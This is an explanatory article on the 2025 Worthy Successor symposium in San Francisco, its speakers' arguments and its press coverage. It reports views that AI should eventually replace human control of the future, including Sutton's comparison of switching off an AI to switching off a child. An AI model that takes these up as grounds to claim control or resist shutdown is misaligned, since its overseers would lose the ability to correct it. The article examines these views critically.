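# The 2025 Worthy Successor Symposium in San Francisco and Its Press Coverage

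## The event, its organizer and its purpose

The symposium "Worthy Successor: AI and the Future After Humankind" took place in San Francisco in June 2025. About 100 people met in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge to discuss what should direct the future of life once artificial intelligence surpasses human beings. Daniel Faggella, an American entrepreneur and podcast host, organized the event and gave the closing talk. The writer Ginevra Davis and the philosopher Michael Edward Johnson also spoke.

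Wired magazine reported the event first, and much of the other coverage draws on its report. *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* (2025), from Today's General Counsel, a publication for company lawyers, includes the attendance figure and the view of the bridge. *Top AI Researchers Meet to Discuss What Comes After Humanity*, Tangermann's article for the technology site Futurism, also gives the price of the mansion. Both articles cite Wired, so their agreement about the mansion is not independent confirmation. The symposium's full title comes from *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025), a hostile essay by the philosopher Émile P. Torres that treats the event as one sign of a wider movement in Silicon Valley.

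The exact day of the symposium is uncertain, but it appears to have taken place in the first half of June. Torres, writing on 11 July, placed it in the previous month, and on 16 June Today's General Counsel summarized Wired's report on the event. Tangermann wrote only that the group met "over the weekend". None of the three mentions a program or a recording.

### What the title means

The discussion took for granted the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. In *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, an interview from before the symposium, Koetsier adds the common expectation that superhuman ability would follow soon after. This expectation matters because Faggella's argument concerns machines that are roughly as far beyond us as we are beyond much simpler animals. There would be little reason to let a machine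 run the world if it only equaled a capable person.

Most research on the safety of such systems is called alignment, the effort to make them pursue the goals and values that people intend. Alignment in this usual sense takes human intentions as the standard, but Faggella asks whether there could be a machine whose judgment about the future we ought to prefer to our own.

Faggella calls the change this would bring the "posthuman transition", a shift from a world directed by humans to one directed by beings that are no longer human. Tangermann describes it, a little narrowly, as humanity willingly handing over power, or perhaps existence itself, to a superhuman intelligence. Such a shift could also happen against our will, or gradually, as people joined their brains to machines. Faggella uses the term when discussing both AGI and "man-machine merger". The term doesn't specify whether any humans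 would remain afterwards.

Faggella uses the term "worthy successor" for the kind of being that would make the transition a good one. He has defined it in at least two ways. In the version Torres quotes, it is a posthuman intelligence "so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly prefer" to have it, instead of humanity, control the government and determine the future path of life. In the version Sutner gives in *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, it is an entity with more capability, intelligence, ability to survive "and (subsequently) moral value than ...".

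These two ideas differ slightly. The first is a test of preference, so the result depends on who "you" are. AI founders and schoolteachers might give different answers about the same machine. The second is a comparison of properties and doesn't depend on anyone's consent. An entity could be cleverer and hardier than all of humanity combined even if hardly anyone gladly preferred its rule.

The word "subsequently" might close the gap, because it reads as a claim that moral value follows from the other three properties. If that is right, a sufficiently capable and durable intelligence would be worth more than we are, and a clear-sighted person might come to prefer it. If it is wrong, the second definition could include something powerful but morally worthless. Torres also quotes the second version but replaces "subsequently" with an ellipsis, although a good part of Faggella's position depends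 on that word.

### Daniel Faggella and The Trajectory

Faggella came to the subject from business. In 2012 he founded Emerj, originally called TechEmergence, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Daniel G. Faggella, M.A*. Emerj describes itself as a publishing and market research company focused on the return large companies get on their AI spending. It earns part of its income by introducing AI vendors to corporate buyers. Faggella told Koetsier that he spent about 80 hours a week on this work, and that his interviews with executives dealt mostly with practical matters, such as where AI was being used in banking. He was Emerj's chief executive from 2018 to 2025 and remains an adviser.

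Faggella's interest in what comes after humanity predates Emerj's success. *Daniel Faggella*, a biography published by the company, dates it to the end of 2012, when he became convinced that further advances in intelligence and sentience would come from AI, neuroscience and new ways of thinking about the mind. He has since wanted to guide technology and policy that may shape "life beyond humanity". He funded Emerj with the proceeds of earlier businesses, including Science of Skill, an online self-defense training company he sold in 2017 for more than $1 million. Emerj's biography and another from the Lifeboat Foundation are probably reliable enough for the outline of his career, though both are promotional and they disagree on whether his master's degree was in cognitive science, as Emerj's says, or positive psychology.

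In April 2024 Faggella started The Trajectory, a podcast and newsletter. In the trailer, *Welcome to The Trajectory*, he promised to cover three questions: who holds power over AGI and what their incentives are, what kind of posthuman future we are or should be moving towards, and what to do about it. The second question grew into an interview series, also called "Worthy Successor", which began before the symposium. In *Joscha Bach*, an episode with the cognitive scientist, he introduced the series as an inquiry into which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity".

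He billed the Bach interview as the sixth and last of the series, but by 22 May 2026 he had reached episode 30, according to the episode list for *The Trajectory* on CastFox, a podcast directory. He also held a second, invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025, which Vox's *The people who want AI to replace humanity* describes. The podcast's guests do not all share the same views. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, suggested in one episode that the successor might be a wiser civilization with AI in it rather than a single entity, and the anthropologist Terrence Deacon called AI a "deep fake of intelligence".

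The idea was in circulation before the podcast had properly begun. In *The Political Singularity and a Worthy Successor*, Wood and Chace interviewed Faggella on their own program after all three had attended a conference on beneficial AGI in Panama City. They discussed how to judge whether a coming superintelligence was a worthy successor, and pointed listeners to his essay on the subject, subtitled "the purpose of AGI". The symposium therefore presented a thesis that Faggella had already been arguing for more than a year.

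### Why Faggella held it

Faggella told Wired, in a remark that Tangermann repeats, that the people at the big labs know that AGI "is likely to end humanity" and do not talk about it "because the incentives don't permit it". He does not name the incentives in that remark, but the natural reading is that he means competition. A company competing for investors, customers and staff has little to gain from announcing that its product may end humanity, and an employee has even less to gain from saying so.

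Faggella makes two claims in that remark. The first is about what people inside the labs believe, and in the passage Tangermann quotes, Faggella supports it only with his own word. The second, that incentives keep them silent, is doubtful because some of the best-known people in the industry have talked about danger at length. Tangermann notes that Elon Musk called unregulated AI possibly the "biggest risk we face as a civilization", and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned of greater inequality and of population control through mass surveillance. Tangermann also suspects that money encourages some of this talk, because a firm that warns of AGI's enormous power is also assuring investors that AGI is near.

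Faggella's complaint is stronger in a narrower form. Executives often warn that AI might do terrible harm, but they much more rarely ask in public whether AI *ought* to take over from humans, and what qualities it would need to deserve to. A corporate communications department would understandably prefer that they avoid the question.

Faggella had earlier given Koetsier an explanation for the silence that had little to do with incentives. Most of the corporate executives he met, including people with doctorates and long experience of AI, would not consider the subject. They expected that in 25 years their children would be taking the grandchildren to the family lake house, much as before, and Faggella thought they found the alternative too unpleasant to think about.

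His other example was Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who had once dismissed the risk and later came to take it very seriously. According to Faggella, Bengio said he was slow to change his mind because the systems he was building had seemed too stupid up close to be dangerous, and because he had resisted the thought that his life's work might help bring about the end of humanity.

Both explanations could be true, since one applies to executives who buy AI and the other to researchers who build it. A symposium might well help if the obstacle is discomfort, because guests spend an afternoon among people who treat the question as normal. It seems less likely to help with commercial pressure, because the guests return to the same employers afterward.

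Faggella described the effort to Wired as "an advocacy group for the slowing down of AI progress, if anything", meant to make sure that the direction was right. The symposium's title suggests impatience for the successor to arrive, but the two are consistent given how he sorts opinions about AI.

He uses a three-by-three grid. The columns are destinations. In "preservation", people never build anything much beyond present-day humanity; in "progression", people enhance themselves and use strong AI, but human identity and values stay at the core; in "ascension", intelligence rises as far above us as we have risen above our distant ancestors. The rows are ways of getting there: strict national and international control, collaboration through treaties and bodies like the United Nations, or open development with no regulation.

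The grid's two choices are separate, so someone can want the most radical outcome and still want to reach it slowly. Faggella told Koetsier that he leaned towards ascension by way of collaboration, and that it might make sense to stay in the progression column "for a little while" first. He put Bengio in that middle square. He put Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist known for his pessimism about controlling AI, near the corner where preservation meets strict control. Faggella said he and Yampolskiy disagree because Yampolskiy gives no weight to anything a posthuman mind might experience, however rich, since that mind would not be human.

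Faggella's support for succession leads him to argue for slower AI development. He does not believe that a worthy successor will appear automatically if developers take the first promising system and add large amounts of computing power. An arms race might produce something powerful that carries nothing of value forward, which he would consider the real catastrophe. He told Koetsier that avoiding this would take coordination and forethought.

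This shows that he does not want to build AGI as fast as possible. It will not reassure people who object to a world no longer run by humans, since a slower approach would still lead to one.

### Who was in the room

The most impressive claims about the audience come from Faggella, the host. In a LinkedIn post that Tangermann quotes, he wrote that the guests included founders of AI companies valued at $100 million to $5 billion and "most of the important philosophical thinkers on AGI". Torres quotes him as also listing "researchers from all the top Western labs", and attributes the whole list to him. Today's General Counsel reports as fact that attendees came from major AI labs. No full guest list has come to light.

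A good turnout of founders would be unsurprising, since Faggella had interviewed nearly a thousand AI leaders by the time he spoke to Koetsier, and his company's business is introducing such people to one another. The claim about the labs is also plausible, but it may mean less than it seems to. It would be true if only one researcher from each lab had attended, and going to a talk in one's own time does not imply an employer's endorsement.

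The claim about philosophers is the most doubtful. "Important" is Faggella's own judgment of people he gathered, and about 100 places, shared with founders and lab researchers, leave little room for most of a field. His podcast does show that he can reach prominent thinkers. In *Michael Johnson*, he lists Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer among those with whom the program has discussed posthuman life, but a recorded interview doesn't show that either attended the symposium.

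The speakers are better documented, because Today's General Counsel names all three, again drawing on Wired. Davis, whose first name it spells "Ginevera", proposed "cosmic alignment", in which AI would pursue values beyond current human understanding. Johnson warned against building AI before anyone understands consciousness, which is his own field. Faggella's notes describe him as a philosopher and neuroscientist, known for work at the Qualia Research Institute on a theory of what makes experiences pleasant or unpleasant. He returned as a guest on The Trajectory in December 2025. Today's General Counsel presents neither Davis nor Johnson as a member of a big AI lab. The published accounts do not record anyone from the labs using the afternoon to say what Faggella believes they cannot say at work.

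## What the three speakers argued

The press accounts of the talks are only a few sentences long. Johnson and Faggella have explained their views at length elsewhere, so their arguments are fairly easy to fill in, but Davis's proposal takes more guesswork.

### Davis and cosmic alignment

Today's General Counsel reports that Davis argued hard-coding human values into AI may be futile and that designers should aim for "cosmic alignment" instead. Tangermann mentions unnamed speakers who described AI seeking universal values that humanity has never known. That was probably Davis's proposal too.

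Neither article gives her reasons, but moral history suggests a good one. If engineers in 1700 had built a powerful machine and fixed their society's values in it, the machine might still be enforcing slavery. Few people then could have listed what their morality was missing. We are probably in the same position, so an AI that permanently held the values of 2025 might preserve mistakes we can't yet see. People also disagree about values now, so whoever hard-coded them would have to pick a side.

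In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He suggests that there may be a "cosmic host", meaning powerful minds elsewhere whose preferences or agreements amount to norms for everyone. If so, we may have both moral and prudential reasons to build a superintelligence that is a "good cosmic citizen". Bostrom compares caring only about humans and other earthly beings to a person's selfishness in pursuing only their own interest. The press accounts don't link Davis to this paper, but the comparison is useful because Bostrom explains where his cosmic values would come from, which Davis, as reported, does not.

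Her two claims also fit together less well than they seem to. If engineers can't get values that we understand into a machine, they will hardly do better with values that nobody understands. Cosmic alignment makes more sense if Davis meant a method of inquiry rather than a list of values. Engineers would build an AI that reasons well about morality and let it follow that reasoning. They would still have to decide what counts as good moral reasoning, using only human judgment.

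The same difficulty arises again when the AI reports its results. Suppose it says that certain patterns of matter have enormous value and proposes replacing a city with them. It may have discovered something, or its training may have gone wrong. People can check a mathematical proof that they could never have found, but nobody has a comparable procedure for checking claims about value.

The AI could explain itself until people agreed, but then human judgment, after some education, would still be the standard. A persuasive enough AI might also convince people of something false. Different teams could build separate AIs and see whether the AIs reached the same answer. Agreement would be some evidence, though not much if all the AIs had learned from the same human writing. Or people could reject any proposed value that clashed too badly with something they were sure of, such as that torture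 is bad. That is probably the safest rule, and it gives human judgment a veto.

The history of slavery supports Davis's argument less here. Abolitionists persuaded people largely by appealing to things they already cared about, such as pain and the breaking up of families. We recognize abolition as progress because we can follow the steps that led to it.

*What Can We Say About the Cosmic Host*, a response to Bostrom, argues that humans reason about morality in language that belongs to human ways of life, so attempts to step outside the human condition "may be doomed". If so, we can't say what we mean when we ask for wholly nonhuman values.

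Davis may have used the phrase "beyond current human understanding" to mean values that we could come to understand with help. An AI that helped us find them would be attractive, but this goal would be close to ordinary alignment, since some versions of alignment already aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. If she meant values that humans could never understand, nobody could tell success from disaster.

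### Johnson on building AI before understanding consciousness

Today's General Counsel summarized Johnson's talk as a warning that people who create AI without understanding consciousness may be building "entities we cannot control or trust". Tangermann also reports a remark, again without naming the speaker, that machines should learn to pursue "the good", because otherwise humans risk enslaving something that can suffer. The remark closely fits Johnson's work.

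He had been asking such questions for at least a year. Seeds of Science, a journal that sent out one of his manuscripts for review in 2024, published an abstract in which he asked what would become of the universe by default if the singularity arrived while the science of consciousness stood still. (The singularity is the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence runs far ahead of ours.)

People could make two mistakes in that situation. They could use a machine as a tool when it can suffer, and because software is easy to copy, a company could repeat the harm millions of times before anyone noticed. Or they could credit a machine with feelings it doesn't have and sacrifice the interests of real people for its sake. In the extreme case, humans would hand the future to machines that talked movingly about joy but experienced nothing, and there might be nobody left for whom anything was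 good or bad.

A government that gave rights to every machine that might be conscious could prevent a lot of cruelty, but it might also give power to machines with no interests. So Johnson has a good case for doing the science first. But *AI and Consciousness*, a philosophical book, argues that we will have manufactured thousands or millions of "disputably conscious" systems before we know whether any of them feel anything.

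Johnson's warning about control is less convincing. An elevator can be trustworthy without feeling anything, and people who feel deeply still betray each other. Whether an AI does what its makers intend depends on its goals and abilities, which engineers can study without a theory of consciousness. The warning is stronger when an AI is trusted to decide what is good for conscious beings. Its makers should then know what pleasure and pain are, and nobody can yet explain that in physical terms.

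### The symmetry theory of valence

Johnson has proposed an answer, though neither Tangermann nor Today's General Counsel mentions it in connection with the symposium. *Principia Qualia* (Johnson, 2017), an extract from a short book he wrote in 2016, offers a hypothesis about valence, or how good or bad an experience feels. It proposes that the more symmetrical the mathematical structure representing an experience, the more pleasant the experience.

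In mathematics, an object is more symmetrical the more ways you can transform it without changing how it looks. A square has eight such turns and flips, if you count leaving it alone. A non-square rectangle has four, and most irregular four-sided shapes have only one, which is leaving them alone. According to Johnson's theory, a blissful moment is more like the square and a miserable one is more like the irregular shape, though the structures involved would be far more complicated.

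QRI's *Symmetry Theory of Valence*, an article from the Qualia Research Institute, which Johnson co-founded, lists four assumptions behind the theory:

- Consciousness is a real and fundamental feature of the universe.
- The laws of physics fully describe how everything behaves, consciousness included.
- A mathematical object can describe any experience precisely.
- That object has regularity and structure.

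QRI intends the theory as a law of nature that holds for every conscious system. If it is true, it applies to a conscious computer as much as to a person.

The article also describes a full solution, which would require a function *C* : *D* → *S* from the set of all possible sequences of brain-scan data (*D*) to the set of all possible moments of consciousness (*S*). This function would turn scan data into the mathematical object for an experience. An "interpreter", *I*, would then give that object's properties, including how pleasant the experience is (its valence). The symmetry theory is the claim that an object's valence, as given by *I*, corresponds to its symmetry.

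Nobody has *C* or *I*. To define them, researchers would first have to settle which physical processes produce consciousness and where one conscious being ends and the next begins. They would also have to choose *S* with care. For any pair of *C* and *I*, infinitely many others give the same readings through different mathematical objects, and those objects need not be equally symmetrical. A researcher who chose freely could therefore make the theory come out true or false. QRI suggests favoring whichever translation from data to object has the shortest description, and expects that plausible candidates would not differ dramatically in symmetry, though no one has shown this.

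The evidence for the theory is mostly indirect. QRI points out that lying on a beach can be unpleasant if you feel restless, and that a catchy song may be unpleasant while you work on a hard problem, even if you would enjoy either alone. These examples make it plausible that pleasantness belongs to an experience as a whole, but they could also fit many other theories. QRI's more specific evidence is that people like symmetrical faces and buildings, and that musical harmony is a kind of symmetry across time.

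The evidence from music is complicated, though. *The pleasantness of sensory dissonance is mediated by musical style and expertise* describes earlier experiments on "harmonicity", the degree to which the overtones of a chord line up like those of a single note. Listeners who liked harmonicity also tended to prefer consonant chords, roughly as Johnson would expect. But the liking for harmonicity was stronger in people with more musical expertise, and the paper's own finding is that style and expertise affect how pleasant dissonance is. Johnson could reply that a trained listener and a beginner have different experiences of the same chord. That's fair, but it would make the symmetry of a sound a poor guide to the symmetry of the experience, so people's enjoyment of harmony would be much weaker evidence for the theory.

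Direct tests would require studying brains. When critics pressed Johnson in 2021 for a study comparing people who were suffering with people at peace, he said his group was analyzing data from experienced meditators and people on MDMA. He called the early results promising but had no peer-reviewed findings.

In *A Review of Principia Qualia*, Jessica Taylor thinks that the theory skips too many levels between physics and experience. If researchers used physical symmetry as a stand-in for the symmetry of an experience, she argues, uniform rocks would count as happy. Johnson has suggested, according to QRI, that the mathematical object may turn out to be just the physical description of whatever is conscious. If so, rocks presumably don't qualify because they have no experience, but ruling them out would require a theory of which things are conscious, which is still missing.

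Taylor also thinks maximizing symmetry would be bad, since she values interestingness, which is closer to complexity. Johnson notes in the book that, if his own hypothesis is applied to integrated information theory, maximizing symmetry would make Φ (phi) drop very rapidly. Φ is the number that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi uses in that theory to measure how conscious a system is. An AI told to make the universe as pleasant as possible might therefore leave hardly any consciousness in it.

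Johnson replied to Taylor that the book does not recommend filling the universe with pleasure and that he now considers himself "a solid believer in virtue ethics". So "the good" at the symposium did not necessarily mean symmetry, or even pleasure.

In *A Paradigm for AI Consciousness* (2024), Johnson argues that atoms are a sturdier basis than bits for explaining consciousness, and that brains and computers differ significantly in the physical respects that matter. If he is right, two systems could produce the same sentences about their feelings while only one of them had any, so an AI's own testimony would be weak evidence of whether it was conscious. Many philosophers disagree with Johnson because they think consciousness depends on what a system does, not on what it is made of.

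### Faggella and axiological cosmism

Faggella closed the symposium with a call for "axiological cosmism", his name for the view that humanity should design successors able to discover new kinds of meaning and value. (Axiology is the philosophical study of value.) Tangermann reports that he invoked Spinoza and Nietzsche and urged humanity to seek out the undiscovered value in the universe. His argument goes roughly like this:

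1. Humans know only a small part of the value that is possible.
2. Minds unlike ours could reach much more of it.
3. It is better for more value to exist, whoever has it.
4. So the moral aim of AGI is to create such minds.

It is easy to accept that most value is undiscovered. A dog can't enjoy a novel, and it would be surprising if human brains, which evolved to keep us alive on one planet, could appreciate everything of value. Faggella's notes to a later interview with Johnson, *Symmetry, Beauty, and the Shape of Consciousness*, describe Johnson's view that human experience is "just one tiny corner" of a vast space of possible minds.

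But that vast space presumably contains agonies we can't imagine as well as new joys, so a wider range than ours is not enough to make a mind worth creating. Faggella does not welcome every possible successor. He discussed "succession scenarios to avoid" with the journalist Robert Wright in January 2026, in a conversation published as *AI After Us*.

The argument depends most on the premise that value counts the same whoever has it. Faggella told the Wall Street Journal that the "eternal locus of all moral value and volition" would not be "f*cking opposable thumbs", a remark that Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* repeats. One can agree that moral value isn't tied to human anatomy and still reject the conclusion. Parents don't have to leave their house to the neighbors' children, even if they know those children are more gifted than their own. It is also doubtful that we owe anything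 to minds that don't exist, since nobody misses out if they are never built.

Someone who accepts the premise might still prefer that people enhance their own minds, or that they use AI to look for new kinds of value without giving it control. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, defended the second option at a later symposium on the worthy successor. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that he wanted a future in which "AI is just a tool for us".

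Futurism instead criticizes people like Faggella for treating humanity as an expendable stepping-stone while assuming that intelligent, conscious beings have an important role in the universe. A stepping-stone can be both important and temporary, but the criticism does raise a question about the word "discover". If value exists only because conscious beings care about things, a new mind would be creating value, not discovering it, and humans would have no more reason to defer to its values than it would have to defer to theirs.

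Faggella asks for two traits in a successor, consciousness and autopoiesis. Autopoiesis is a system's capacity to produce and renew itself. *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* traces the idea to work that Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela published in 1972. A living cell, the usual example, makes the molecules and membrane it consists of, and these keep the cell going.

Faggella's argument needs both traits because each makes up for what the other lacks. A conscious machine that couldn't maintain itself might have wonderful experiences, but they would end when it broke down. A self-renewing machine without consciousness could spread across the galaxy, but nothing it did would matter to it. Faggella told Sutner and Ajao that "keeping the torch of life alive" would mean a posthuman intelligence that could populate galaxies and perhaps even "escape into other dimensions". Autopoiesis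 would help it last long enough to do so.

Requiring consciousness fixes a weakness in the definition from Faggella's essay on the worthy successor, which let a machine qualify with only capability, intelligence and the ability to survive. Faggella and Wright spent about seven minutes discussing whether AI sentience matters, just before they turned to the two traits.

Some scientists, such as the neuroscientist Anil Seth, think the traits are linked. Seth doubts that AI can be conscious partly because it is not autopoietic. If he is right, Faggella has only one requirement, because any conscious successor would already be able to renew itself. But *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* questions whether consciousness requires autopoiesis, and describes an AI system that would be minimally autopoietic. Engineers might find autopoiesis fairly easy to provide.

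*Could All Life Be Sentient* (2025) examines the idea that every living thing feels, starting from the "enactive" view that life is a process of creating and pursuing value. For example, a bacterium swims towards sugar, which is good for it. The paper finds a plausible case that all life is sentient, but also a gap between responding to what is good or bad for you and feeling it as pleasant or unpleasant. A machine that repaired and rebuilt itself might likewise respond to what is good or bad for it without feeling anything pleasant or unpleasant.

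Faggella also seems to use "autopoiesis" more broadly than biologists do. A cell can renew itself for years without doing anything new, but a successor meant to discover value has to explore and change as well as persist.

### What should guide AI

All three speakers reportedly thought an AI should be guided by more than what people currently want, but they disagreed about what else should guide it. Davis wanted the AI to look for values that humans don't yet have. Johnson wanted humans to understand consciousness before building anything powerful, so that "the good" would have some content. Faggella would eventually let the successor decide, provided it was the right kind of being.

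Davis might accept an AI that reasoned brilliantly about morality but felt nothing, since her proposal, as reported, does not require the machine to feel. Faggella could not accept it as a successor, and Johnson would want to know how anyone had established that it felt nothing. A machine in unchanging bliss would do well on Johnson's theory of valence, but Faggella would see little value in it because it would never discover anything. Under all three views, people would have to decide whether a machine was the right one before they could rely on its judgment.

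## How the press retold the event

Tangermann's article in Futurism, the summary in Today's General Counsel and a later piece in the Mexican edition of the business newspaper El Cronista all rely on Wired's original report and include no interviews of their own. Their accounts still differ so much that a reader of Futurism would think the guests were daydreaming, while a reader of El Cronista would think they had decided what will follow the human race.

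### Three versions of one report

Tangermann's headline was "Top AI Researchers Meet to Discuss What Comes After Humanity", and the line below it was "AGI is likely to end humanity." Faggella had used those words while accusing the big labs of keeping quiet about what they know. The quotation looks like the researchers' forecast when it appears alone under that headline.

Tangermann elevates the guests in the headline but makes fun of them in the text, calling the symposium a "lavish party" and a "soirée" where people steeped themselves in a "largely fantastical" future. Two sentences near the end cover the talks, without naming Davis or Johnson. Tangermann also calls Faggella a "generative AI entrepreneur", which makes it sound as if he builds chatbots, although his company sells research about the AI market.

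Today's General Counsel chose a milder headline, "AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future", and gave more space to the talks. It is the most useful of the three for learning what the speakers argued. It also suggests that lawyers prepare for new rules on intellectual property, liability for autonomous systems and long-term existential risk. That advice may be sensible, but the first two topics have little to do with the talks as reported.

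Today's General Counsel also complains in its summary that climate change and threats to democracy "remain unacknowledged". An afternoon symposium on AI can reasonably leave out climate change. The complaint about democracy is stronger than the publication seems to realize, because Faggella's "worthy successor" would control the government, and Faggella has not explained how voters could remove it.

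Some months later, El Cronista wrote that more than 100 philosophers, business people and scientists had met to debate scenarios for the end of the world. Under a subheading that translates as "The experts have already decided", the paper said the event had determined which successor would be worthy of humanity after its extinction. In the next sentence, it made the much weaker suggestion that an AI *could* be the heir.

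Neither Tangermann nor Today's General Counsel reports a vote, a joint statement or any agreed conclusion. Johnson's talk was a warning about building such machines too soon, and Faggella's "worthy successor" is a standard for judging future machines, so there was no candidate to choose. El Cronista also takes human extinction for granted and treats the succession as the only open question, whereas Faggella was asking whether humans should hand over control.

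Faggella's remark about the labs changed in a similar way. Tangermann presents it as a comment to Wired, but El Cronista puts it under a heading about technology elites acknowledging the elephant in the room and introduces it as one of several disturbing revelations heard at the meeting. This makes an organizer's opinion of the labs read almost like a confession by the labs themselves. El Cronista treats Faggella's proposal fairly, describing it as thoughtful rather than reckless and explaining that he thinks people who build their own replacement have a duty to design it properly.

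### Where the "top minds" came from

Tangermann begins by calling the guests "a group of the top minds in AI". The article's only evidence for their standing is what Faggella wrote on LinkedIn about founders and philosophers. Only the longer version that Torres quotes mentions researchers, including some from "all the top Western labs". If the headline came from that line, it applied "top" to the people instead of the labs. A large lab employs hundreds of researchers, most of whom are not among the leading minds in their field.

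Praise for guests is normal in a host's LinkedIn post, but the press repeated it without attributing it to the host. Today's General Counsel calls the guests "AI experts". El Cronista credits them with great experience in AI, but says the full guest list is unknown and gives Faggella, Davis and Johnson as the most important names. They are an entrepreneur, a writer and a philosopher. None of the three articles names a researcher from an AI lab who attended.

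Much of the story's news value depends on who attended. A discussion of the end of human rule would be alarming among people who run AI labs, but only a curiosity among a hundred unknown enthusiasts. The published evidence doesn't show where between these two the symposium fell.

### The objection that AGI was far off

Tangermann mainly criticized the symposium for treating AGI as a given when the technology "isn't even close to existing". He cited language models that hallucinate, or state invented things as fact, and a paper Apple researchers had released the week before.

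Discussing AGI isn't necessarily fantasy, even if AGI is remote. A commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank, also argues that AI firms are not very close to a system that could threaten us. It concedes that this contradicts the industry consensus, since many people there expect AGI by 2030 or sooner because they think larger models and more computing power will be enough. Yet Brookings concludes that the risks "must eventually be faced" if the labs want to build such systems. Faggella thinks a good outcome needs international coordination and a lot of moral reflection. Both are slow, so a distant AGI would give people time to do them properly and little reason to put them off.

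The Apple paper was Tangermann's most specific evidence. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models, which are language models that write out long chains of working before they answer. The researchers used puzzles because standard mathematics questions may have appeared in the models' training data, and because they could make a puzzle harder without changing its rules.

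In one of the four puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, getting pairs of people across a river, and rearranging blocks. The researchers collected 25 answers from each model at each level of difficulty and checked every move with a simulator.

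On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but on the hardest, the accuracy of both kinds fell to roughly zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, was nearly perfect with five disks but began to fail at eight. Near the point of collapse, the models wrote out less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the exact procedure for solving the puzzle didn't help.

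Tangermann therefore quoted the finding accurately. Shojaee and colleagues also suggested that current methods might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". But they described their puzzles as "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks", and results on these puzzles fall well short of supporting a forecast about AGI. Many people would make a mistake while writing out a thousand moves by hand, and we don't usually conclude that they can't reason.

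### The rebuttal and later tests

Lawsen (2025) led the defense of the models in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, and credited one of them, Claude Opus, with most of the writing. The most damaging point was that the models had scored zero on versions of the river puzzle that cannot be solved. Under the rules, six or more pairs cannot get across in a boat that holds three.

Lawsen also argued that models sometimes cut long answers short on purpose. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the moves, several models did very well with 15 disks, which require 32,767 moves. Lawsen acknowledged running too few trials for firm statistics.

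Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible river puzzles and the largest Hanoi puzzles from a revised version, but defended their conclusion. They pointed out that with eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 of 255. This is a good reply, because a model that was only shortening its output would stop early rather than make a wrong move. The models had also mostly failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

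In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, the Spanish team of Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the tests with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used only river puzzles that have a solution, and the model got as many as 100 pairs across with a boat for four. On the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, so the length of the answer was unlikely to be the obstacle, but the model still stumbled at around eight disks. Lawsen was right about the river puzzles, but output limits don't fully explain the failures on the Tower of Hanoi.

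By November 2025 a different kind of system had overcome those failures. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes how it completed the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system gave each move to a fresh copy of a model, with only the information required for that move, and collected answers until one was ahead by a set number of votes.

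The voting matters because small errors add up. A model that is right 99% of the time will probably go wrong within about a hundred moves. If its errors are independent and it always makes the same wrong move when it fails, requiring a lead of four votes would cut the error rate from one in a hundred to about one in a hundred million, according to Meyerson and colleagues' formula. Relatively small models without special reasoning training were good enough. However, the researchers had divided the task into steps themselves, so the result shows that such a system can reliably carry out a very long plan but doesn't show that it can devise one.

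Later research supports part of Apple's finding. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy tends to rise and then fall as models reason for longer, and that models often put too much effort into simple problems and too little into hard ones. Researchers still disagree about what causes the errors. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes them to limits on a model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text, while a competing explanation attributes them to the difficulty of the individual steps.

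By late 2026, AI systems had advanced far beyond the puzzles Tangermann cited, and the leading models were much more capable than any Apple had tested. The speakers' assumption that AGI was coming therefore looks much more reasonable than it did in Futurism. But these advances don't show that a machine would be conscious, find values worth having or deserve to direct the future, and the talks were mostly about those questions.

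### From one event to a type of person

In October 2025 the Wall Street Journal published an essay by David A. Price on people he called the "Cheerful Apocalyptics". Price already knew of two camps, optimists who thought people could align AI with human interests and "doomers" who wanted to stop building it before it killed everyone. He had now met a third group, who didn't see why human replacement was such a problem. *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, a post on the technology news forum Slashdot, quotes the essay at length, including his description of their view as "a niche position in the AI world" with "influential believers".

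Price's most prominent example is Richard Sutton, who received the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, in 2025. Sutton compared AIs to children and asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. He told Price there was nothing sacred about human DNA, and that if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, their end would be acceptable. The virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, a critic of such views, told Price they were common in conversation at AI researchers' dinners and parties. Lanier thought few people actually believed them, but that those few held very influential positions.

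Price quotes Faggella, whose remark about opposable thumbs comes from this essay. Neither the extracts on Slashdot nor Futurism's account of the essay mentions the San Francisco symposium.

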